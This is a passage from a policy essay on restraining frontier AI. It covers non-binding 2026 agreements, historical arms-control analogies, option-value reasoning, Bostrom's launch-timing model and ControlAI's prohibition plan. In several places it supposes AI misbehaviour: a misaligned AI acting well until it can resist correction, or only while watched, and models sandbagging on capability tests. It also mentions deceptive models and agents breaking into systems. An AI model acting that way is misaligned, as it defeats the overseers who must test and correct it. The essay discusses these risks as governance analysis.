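Industries rarely ask for limits on their main product, so the calls gave legislators an unusual opening. But they committed the companies to little. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the leading laboratories could in theory have slowed down at any time, but competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way. A company that calls for everybody to slow down gives up nothing until its rivals agree. Anthropic and OpenAI did promise, without waiting for others, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Some critics doubted the motive, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

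### Trump's changing responses

President Trump's statements over the next ten weeks are hard to fit into a single policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). The following week, at the United Nations, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). By the end of that week he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI risks, and on 29 September he signed a safety accord with six companies. On 2 October The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed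 "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

Trump's tone changed more than his position. He consistently opposed binding rules and wanted to keep the American lead, but he was willing to sign measures within those limits. Two of Kingdon's conditions were largely met, since many officials saw a problem and plenty of people had proposals. The third, political support, was missing at the top of the American government. Congress can pass laws that a president dislikes, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

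### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind). Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control. Internal systems monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

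None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may advance, which is probably why Zuckerberg could sign the same document as Amodei. The document also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The Accord does allow for later laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, records that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's reaction is the more worrying one under Kingdon's theory, because a window can close when people believe they have solved the problem. By November, Amodei was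 proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### The US-China incident hotline

The agreement between Trump and Xi, announced on 25 and 26 September, set up a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments, except that the American version calls the technology "super intelligence". The agreement is better supported because both governments confirmed it. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), though some analysts thought that regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

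A hotline's usefulness depends on the rules for using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. That worry is realistic after the break-in at Hugging Face, because a similar swarm of American agents inside a Chinese power company's network would look much like an act of war.

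Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the two countries to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Its scope is unclear because Bessent, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. An understanding limited to major operations would let an AI choose individual targets once a general had approved the campaign.

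### The Paris Call and the appeal from the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. The companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories also promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for restraint,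 did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

President Macron had named three priorities: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). Alerts are the least burdensome of these for the signatories and the most similar to the US-China channel. If governments were to converge on one measure, it would most likely be incident reporting.

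The broadest appeal came from United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres, who on 23 November called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera). In September, the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control. A Secretary-General can't oblige any state to develop the framework. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to press governments for most of the year he gave them.

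### What anyone is obliged to do

The commitments made in the autumn were all non-binding statements, which nobody could enforce in court or hold a state to under a treaty.

| Event in 2026 | What those involved undertook | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads' calls, September | Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators | Nobody outside the companies |
| US-China channel, September | To talk about risks and report incidents | Nobody; no public threshold for reporting |
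| White House Accord, September | Internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | Nobody; "morally binding" |
| Paris Call, November | Shutdown mechanisms, alerts, some outside testing | Nobody; no deadlines |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November | Humans to take part in military decisions | Nobody; scope unclear |
| Guterres's appeal, November | Nothing yet | Nobody |

Governments did act in the same months, but with legal powers they already had. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same day, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*). The chip rules are meant to hold back a rival and the lawsuit concerns past harm, so neither limits what an American company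 may build next.

Statements can lead to stronger measures. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline limited no weapons and probably didn't cause the treaty, but it shows that a modest agreement need not use up the political will for a stronger one. The autumn of 2026 produced several modest agreements in about ten weeks, which is fast for diplomacy. If the dialogue with China leads to shared thresholds, or Congress turns the Accord's audits into law, the break-in will have led to important changes.

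### Whether missed windows stay shut

Three older attempts at international control help show whether a lost opportunity comes back. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect all other nuclear activity, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan stalled within months, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

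The chance to put nuclear weapons under international ownership while only one country had them never came back. It may never have been a real chance, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 to build the bomb and had little reason to trust an authority that the Americans had designed. Weaker controls became possible later, including international inspectors from 1957 and limits on missiles in 1972, but by then each side had thousands of warheads. The Baruch Plan therefore supports a qualified version of premise 3, in which the best option disappears for good but worse ones open after years of extra danger.

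The wait for a second-best agreement might be harder to survive with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. People had to decide to launch those weapons, and the fear of retaliation restrained them. A misaligned superintelligence could act without any human decision. But nobody has built one yet, so in that respect governments are still in a better position than Baruch was.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that states can agree to limit a dangerous technology. In March 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, up from four. Five years later the treaty opened for signature. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. Today there are nine nuclear powers. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled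 them.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional on a failure to act, so it wasn't a bad forecast just because it didn't come true. The spread of nuclear weapons had looked unstoppable, but it slowed. The treaty wasn't the only reason. American and Soviet protection made bombs less necessary for many allies, and both superpowers pressured countries that tried to build them. The treaty came 23 years after the first bombs, by which time there were five declared nuclear powers. Most advocates of restraint on AI think governments can't wait that long.

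Two differences make the comparison less encouraging for AI. Producing the material for a bomb takes large plants, while anybody with the weights can copy a model. The nuclear treaty also didn't have to work perfectly. India, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons after it opened for signature and kept them, without causing a nuclear war. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause extinction, an AI treaty with that record would fail.

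The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed a convention in 1985, but it set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs. They tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

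The Montreal Protocol shows that a weak first agreement can grow into a strong one, and that governments can act before scientists have settled every question, since most of the proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole came after the signing. Both points count in favour of the statements of 2026. But CFCs had substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986. Frontier AI has no safe substitute that would earn its developers as much money.

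Ozone depletion was also slow enough that a delayed response could still work. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the protocol. If the compute needed for a dangerous AI model fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million in that time. Even if it fell by a factor of only 1.6 each year, the total drop would be a factor of about 450.

### Waiting for a warning event

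Someone who finds the politics hopeless today might decide to wait until an accident changes people's minds. History gives this strategy some support. A bill that had been stuck for years was revived after a medicine poisoned people, the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline, and the break-in at Hugging Face helped put AI on the agenda of the UN Security Council. A policy that follows a visible disaster may also last longer, because voters remember why they accepted it.

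Waiting for a warning event could fail because a catastrophe might come first, or might come before governments have responded to the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that warning events are ten times as frequent as catastrophes. The chance that a warning comes first is then 10/11, or 91 per cent. If governments need three years to respond, and each year carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting a warning and enough time to act is about 78 per cent. If capabilities have grown so much that the yearly risk is 20 per cent, the chance falls to about 47 per cent.

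Even these figures depend on small failures coming before large ones. This happens with aircraft, where crashes reveal faults that engineers then fix. But a misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, so the first clear sign of trouble could be the catastrophe itself. Agents that attack a website during testing are less frightening in this respect than agents that would have waited, because people can learn from the break-in.

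Leicht expects so many alarms after AGI arrives that officials will struggle to tell which ones matter. They may also disagree about what an incident shows. Within ten weeks of the break-in, a UN panel saw the events as a sign that safeguards were unravelling, while the American president saw them as a hoax. People may also get used to incidents that do no lasting harm.

Laws written in a hurry can be bad. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. After an AI disaster, a frightened legislature might create an agency with sweeping powers over AI chips, without courts and auditors to check how it uses them.

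Rushed rules also tend to address the most recent accident. After several models had broken into other people's systems, the signatories of the White House Accord agreed that companies should make sure their models don't do that. The rule is sensible, but it would do little about a company that was automating its own research too quickly. People see a cyberattack mainly as a warning about cyberattacks, and only those who already worry about loss of control see it as a warning about that too.

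Governments could get more out of a warning by deciding beforehand which incidents would lead to which measures. The US-China channel would be a natural place to start, since it needs an agreed threshold anyway. Outsiders would have to be able to check whether the threshold had been crossed, because a company that expects its next incident report to trigger a halt has a strong reason not to file it.

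## Acting early under uncertainty and the value of delay

A plan for responding to a warning event doesn't settle what governments should do before one happens. Premise 5 of the narrow-path argument is that they should act before the evidence is complete. In the 1970s, economists worked out when it makes sense to give something up to keep a choice open. Their reasoning supports some early measures on AI, but also caution about those measures, because a law can be as hard to undo as a technology.

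### Keeping a choice open

The theory began with decisions about whether to develop wild land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately, considered an owner who cannot undo development but will later learn more about the land's value. Such an owner has a reason to wait that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

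The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. Preserving it permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. To complete the example, suppose that both outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 200.

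| Decision today | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest | 200 |
| Preserve it for good | (320 + 60) / 2 = 190 |
| Wait, then choose | (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 |

A government that considered only the first two choices would clear the forest. Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing it now, because the government can still clear it later if the forest proves disappointing. This extra 30 is the option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation only compares averages, but it would be zero if the government learned nothing while it waited.

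Building a dangerous superintelligence would be irreversible, like clearing a forest. But governments can't keep the option of restraint by doing nothing, because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime. Governments have to act to preserve that option, like a forest owner who must hire guards to stop other people from felling the trees.

Another difference is how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. If people could learn only by developing some of the land, waiting would teach them nothing. AI developers often say they are in this position, because much of what they need to know about safety comes from studying powerful models.

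Option value can also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than what the forests were worth. Disagreements about early action on AI may likewise be mostly about how dangerous AI is.

### What the option of restraint is worth

Suppose restraint will prove necessary with probability *p*. Unless governments act now, they will lose the option with probability *q*. Having the option when they need it saves *L*, after subtracting the cost of restraint itself. Keeping the option is then worth up to

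*p* × *q* × *L*

With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 1,000, the answer is 50, so a government that is 90 per cent sure it will never need restraint should still be willing to give up as much as 50 to keep restraint possible. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

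The figure is a maximum because few measures would preserve the option with certainty. If tracking chips cut *q* from 0.5 to 0.3, tracking would be worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20. If there were also only a 50% chance that governments would recognise the need for restraint and act on it, its value would fall to 10.

On the other hand, *q* should be the chance of losing the option in those futures where governments need it, which is probably higher than the average across all futures. Rapid algorithmic progress makes AI dangerous sooner, and it also makes compute thresholds ineffective sooner. If *q* were 0.8 in those futures, keeping the option would be worth up to 80.

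The answer changes if early rules are hard to repeal. Suppose a rule costs 5 a year and it will take four years to find out whether restraint is necessary. If the government can then repeal the rule, the total cost is 20, well below the option's value of 50. But if the rule would stay in force for another 20 years, it would cost a further 100 in the 90 per cent of cases where restraint was unnecessary. The expected total is then 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110, more than twice the option's value. If an unnecessary rule has a chance *s* of staying in force for those 20 years, the expected cost is 20 + 90*s*, which exceeds 50 once *s* is above one third.

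The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where a government may not be able to recover money spent on cutting emissions, or to reverse the warming if it spends too little. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason for early measures that are cheap and easy to cancel than for an expensive rule that might last for decades.

### *Radical Optionality*

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI base a strategy on this reasoning. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

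Their April 2026 essay rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. And building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists to start.

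Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments better information. Developers would publish some facts about their safety precautions and report more sensitive ones to a government agency, and auditors would later check the developers' claims. Winter and Bullock point out that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required little more than an email from about five companies every few months. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to manage those risks.

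Other measures would make governments more competent. Governments would pay enough to attract AI experts, keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies, test models themselves, share the results with allies and set security standards to protect model weights from theft. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

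They also want rules that can adapt. For example, legislators could pass requirements that take effect only if a specified event occurs, or let an agency decide which models count as "frontier". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its best reasoning system.

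The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would still be worth the money. This argument is convincing for budgets because a century of world output at today's level is worth over $10,000 trillion. A programme with a 5 per cent chance of cutting the risk of losing that output by 0.01 percentage points would therefore have an expected benefit of $50 billion. The argument is less convincing for political capital, because a legislature that spends a year on one AI bill may have no time for a better one.

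Winter and Bullock argue against heavy rules now, partly because governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. They add that rules tend to last longer than people expect, that restricting AI in democracies might move the research to authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also judge that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, and argue that their measures deserve support in the meantime, even from people who want such a treaty.

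How long a rule lasts depends a good deal on its legal form. The American reporting rule rested on an executive order, and officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked that order. A statute is much harder to remove. Winter and Bullock cite this difficulty as a reason to oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban later.

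But the same fact weakens the plan to regulate once the need is clear, because a legislature that struggles to repeal a law will also struggle to pass one in time. Triggers written into law beforehand could solve this, but only if somebody has the power to act when they are met. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, since a government could use them to punish its opponents. That is reasonable, but an agency could then detect a dangerous model and have no authority to stop it.

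Another objection is that regulators with new tools will look for excuses to use them. In the worked example, if a government that kept the option of restraint had a 10 per cent chance of using it needlessly, causing a harm of 200, the expected harm would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 9, because the government would have lost the option half the time anyway. The option would still be worth up to 41. The objection is more serious for powers that are easy to abuse, and hiring experts or testing models gives officials few such powers.

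### Barnett's stronger measures

Barnett also wants to preserve options without giving up much today, but proposes more demanding measures to do so. Winter and Bullock mostly try to keep governments competent, but Barnett worries that even a competent government might find that restraint had become technically impossible.

| | Winter and Bullock | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Similar, possibly with resident inspectors |
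| Existing and new chips | No tracking | Location tracking and monitoring |
| Chip factories | No controls | Limits on exporting the equipment |
| Other countries | Share information with allies | Also exchange information with China |
| When to restrict AI | Once the need is clear | Before AI can automate AI research |

Barnett proposes that governments look for existing stockpiles of chips and require new chips to verify their location before running. Small customers would mostly rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, so that the hardware stayed in a few large data centres. Governments would also fund methods for telling training from inference on a chip, so that people could keep using existing models while AI development was restrained. These methods would have to withstand tampering by a hostile state.

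Diplomacy would begin with the United States and China telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would help them judge when to stop and give them practice for inspections.

Barnett's list fits the technical problem better. If a dangerous model could soon run on a few untracked chips, even an excellent testing agency could do little about the dangers it found. The two strategies also differ on how much evidence to wait for. Barnett wants restraint before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because no government could verify that a rival had deleted one. If a government waited until the need was clear, such a model might already exist, and restricting training would no longer be enough.

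However, the drawbacks may be larger than Barnett's phrase "relatively small" suggests. A chip that runs only after proving its location would also help an authoritarian government identify its users. Moving customers from owning chips to renting them gives the largest cloud companies more power. Export controls keep chipmaking concentrated for now, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own industry. A government could stop requiring a feature in new chips, but nobody can remove it from the chips customers already have. Funding research into monitoring is the easiest of these measures to justify, since it creates an option without obliging anyone to use it.

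### When a pause would teach people something

Preparing to restrain AI still leaves the question of when to do it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause had made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compared using them to study the alignment of advanced AI with experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

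Amodei thinks this has changed. Today's models show deception and other misbehaviour, so researchers can study how it arises and try to correct it. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. This is the situation Hanemann describes, in which people learn by developing the technology and not just by waiting.

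One reply is that waiting for models worth studying uses up the window for acting. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that AI is already helping to build the next generation of AI. So by the time models are worth studying, they are close to the ones Barnett wants nobody to train. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites another writer's March 2025 argument there against plans to race ahead and slow down only when AGI was imminent.

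Governments could also have done useful work in 2023 that didn't need better models, such as tracking chips, training inspectors or developing verification methods. This work would make a later pause easier to enforce. Amodei's question is a good objection to a pause meant only for alignment research, but a weaker objection to a pause meant for this work.

A rough calculation can combine the two considerations. Suppose a one-year pause, if it held, would have reduced the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in 2023, and would reduce it by 5 points now and 8 points in 2028. Suppose also that the chance of it holding falls from 80 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent now and 10 per cent in 2028. The expected reductions are then 0.8, 2.5 and 0.8 points. On these invented numbers, now is the best time to pause, because the models have become informative and governments still have some control.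 If early chip tracking kept the chance at 50 per cent in 2028, the expected reduction from a pause that year would be 4 points. People who favour a later pause therefore have a strong reason to support early preparations for it.

### Bostrom's model of the best time

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to delay superintelligence if only people alive today matter. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

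The simplest version of his model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

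People could also launch later, after more safety research. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks continuously at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of research reduces the risk of dying in the launch by more than people's risk of dying from other causes that year. Very slow safety research therefore favours launching early, because waiting achieves little. Very fast research also favours an early launch, because it soon removes most of the risk. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and research moves at an intermediate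 pace.

Bostrom then divides the delay into the time before AGI is ready to use and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is ready, because researchers can test the real system and have it help them. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing before launch, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 or 50 per cent. With his standard assumptions, it would be best to skip those five years if possible, pause for 1.3 years with the finished system and then launch.

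The plan works best if decisions depend on tests instead of a fixed date. In another scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Launching can therefore be optimal in the model even with about a one-in-nine chance that everyone dies.

A late pause also carries risks. Someone would already have a finished AGI system, which spies could steal and which might behave well only while researchers watched. Rivals might be months away from building their own. Bostrom acknowledges that the current leaders are only a few months ahead, which leaves any one of them little time to pause. His result therefore depends on governments being able to enforce a pause, an ability Barnett fears they will lose.

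### Whose lives count

Carlsmith disputes the death rate in Bostrom's model. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which follows from an average of 40 years left to live. But about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Putting that rate into Bostrom's formula gives much longer delays.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 10% a year: Bostrom's rate | Same, Carlsmith's rate | Risk falls 50% a year: Bostrom's rate | Same, Carlsmith's rate |
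|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11.4 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24.6 years | 4.6 years | 6.4 years |

Carlsmith's rate is better for a delay of a few years because it reflects how many people would die during that time. Over decades, the people alive today would age and their death rate would rise, so the longest delays in the table are too long. The correction still matters most for the decisions governments are likely to face. At an initial risk of 20 per cent, it can lengthen the delay from months to years.

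A more basic objection is that the model leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent all future people from being born, while a delay would harm them much less. Carlsmith suggests giving them a large weight and comparing the risk from AI with the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. If that background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting would be worthwhile for about 29 years. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could enforce a pause for decades, but concludes that a delay of at least a few years would be worthwhile if governments could start and end it sensibly.

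Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, even when future people are considered, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Even people alive today may not want what the model recommends for them. Bostrom notes that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Read that way, the simple version of the model would approve a plan that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life, which hardly anyone would accept. Many people also want their children to live and the world to go on, which life expectancy doesn't capture. One defence, made in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that this way of counting may be one part of a more complex ethical view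 and is worth studying separately.

The interests of existing people also conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, while healthy young people can wait longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually shorten the best delay.

Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but some readers took it as a case for speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as an argument for going ahead and perhaps pausing at the very end.

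### The costs of delay

The most obvious harm from delay is that it postpones medical advances. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people now alive, so a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.75 points to be worthwhile if we count only these lives. The true harm is probably smaller, because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors, and AI built for a narrow purpose could go on improving medicine during a halt. But it would not be negligible, which is a good reason not to demand proof of perfect safety before development resumes.

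Another drawback of delay is a build-up of unused capacity, which researchers call an overhang. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year through a two-year pause in training, it would be roughly eleven times as large by the end, and better algorithms would make each chip more useful. Developers might then jump to a far more powerful model without first learning from the ones in between.

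A pause that covers training but not chip production or algorithmic research makes a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and people would use many of the chips to run existing models. Governments could also raise a compute threshold in steps instead of removing it all at once. Carlsmith recommends a system of this kind, in which developers must satisfy safety standards at each new level of capability.

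Less careful developers might also catch up. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years. Research might slow during a pause because experiments also need chips, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

The risk of slowing down depends on whether others also slow down. Carlsmith gives an example in which your country's superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, a rival's has a 60 per cent chance, and the risk falls to 10 per cent if neither country rushes. Slowing down alone raises the risk by 10 percentage points, while slowing down together lowers it by 40. A country that expects its rival to hold back therefore has good reason to do the same, so the choice isn't necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, in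 which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But mutual restraint requires each side to believe the other will hold back, and a leader who thinks AI is safe may race regardless.

Bostrom also lists political risks. If nothing happens during an early pause, people might decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it mattered. This supports Amodei's 2023 view. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move the work into more secretive programs with a greater focus on weapons. A temporary halt could also become permanent if officials kept finding new reasons to postpone the launch.

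A pause can also end too soon if a new government abandons it or a rival cheats. Measures to prevent this, such as a permanent inspectorate or penalties for leaving the agreement, would also make the pause harder to lift once it had served its purpose.

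## Plans that prohibit superintelligence

Three published plans would forbid superintelligence until people know how to control it, despite the drawbacks of a long halt, including the risk that it becomes hard to lift. They are ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (October 2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), and MIRI's draft international agreement (November 2025). All three rely on limits on computing power because nobody can measure intelligence directly, but their limits on training differ by as much as a factor of 1,000.

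### The phases and prohibitions of *A Narrow Path*

Andrea Miotti, the founder and director of ControlAI, explained the plan in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, they would set up international institutions so that these laws survived competition between states and companies. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would learn to build AI that could transform the economy while remaining a tool.

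Miotti calls the 20 years a "forcing function". Setting a specific number made the planners ask whether each measure would hold that long, not just whether it would help a little. The number is also a guess at how long it takes to build institutions and a new science. The plan aims for at least 20 years, so its measures are designed to last that long but not to expire then.

Phase 0 has four prohibitions, and the first, on superintelligence, is the hardest to define. ControlAI's policy brief says AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, while its campaign material defines superintelligence as more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A model slightly better than people at most office work would be illegal under the first definition but far below the threshold of the second.

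Miotti admits that there is no measure of intelligence and compares the situation to the study of heat before thermometers. As a stopgap, he would test AI on the same tasks as human remote workers and treat any system that did better as if it had crossed a compute threshold. This is much more concrete than either definition. Hong's trial of models on Epoch AI's own work was roughly this kind of test. But a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The warning could also come too late, since an AI that beats remote workers at everything can probably do AI research.

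The second prohibition bars AIs from improving AIs. It covers only "found systems", ControlAI's name for AI that developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. Miotti's clearest example of a violation was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Engineers could still improve AI themselves and have AI transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could still use AI to design chips. Courts would decide borderline cases.

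Some early readers thought the plan was too demanding. starship006 (2024), in *Note 1*, called its safety conditions costly and likely to be unpopular. A commenter on LessWrong suspected that the rule on AIs improving AIs wasn't worth including, because it would add little protection and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The objection about protection is now less convincing, because AI appears to be speeding up its own development at Anthropic, and the rule would restrain the process that most worries forecasters. But this also strengthens the objection about popularity, since the rule would now disrupt much of the leading companies' daily work, when in 2024 it would have changed only a few habits.

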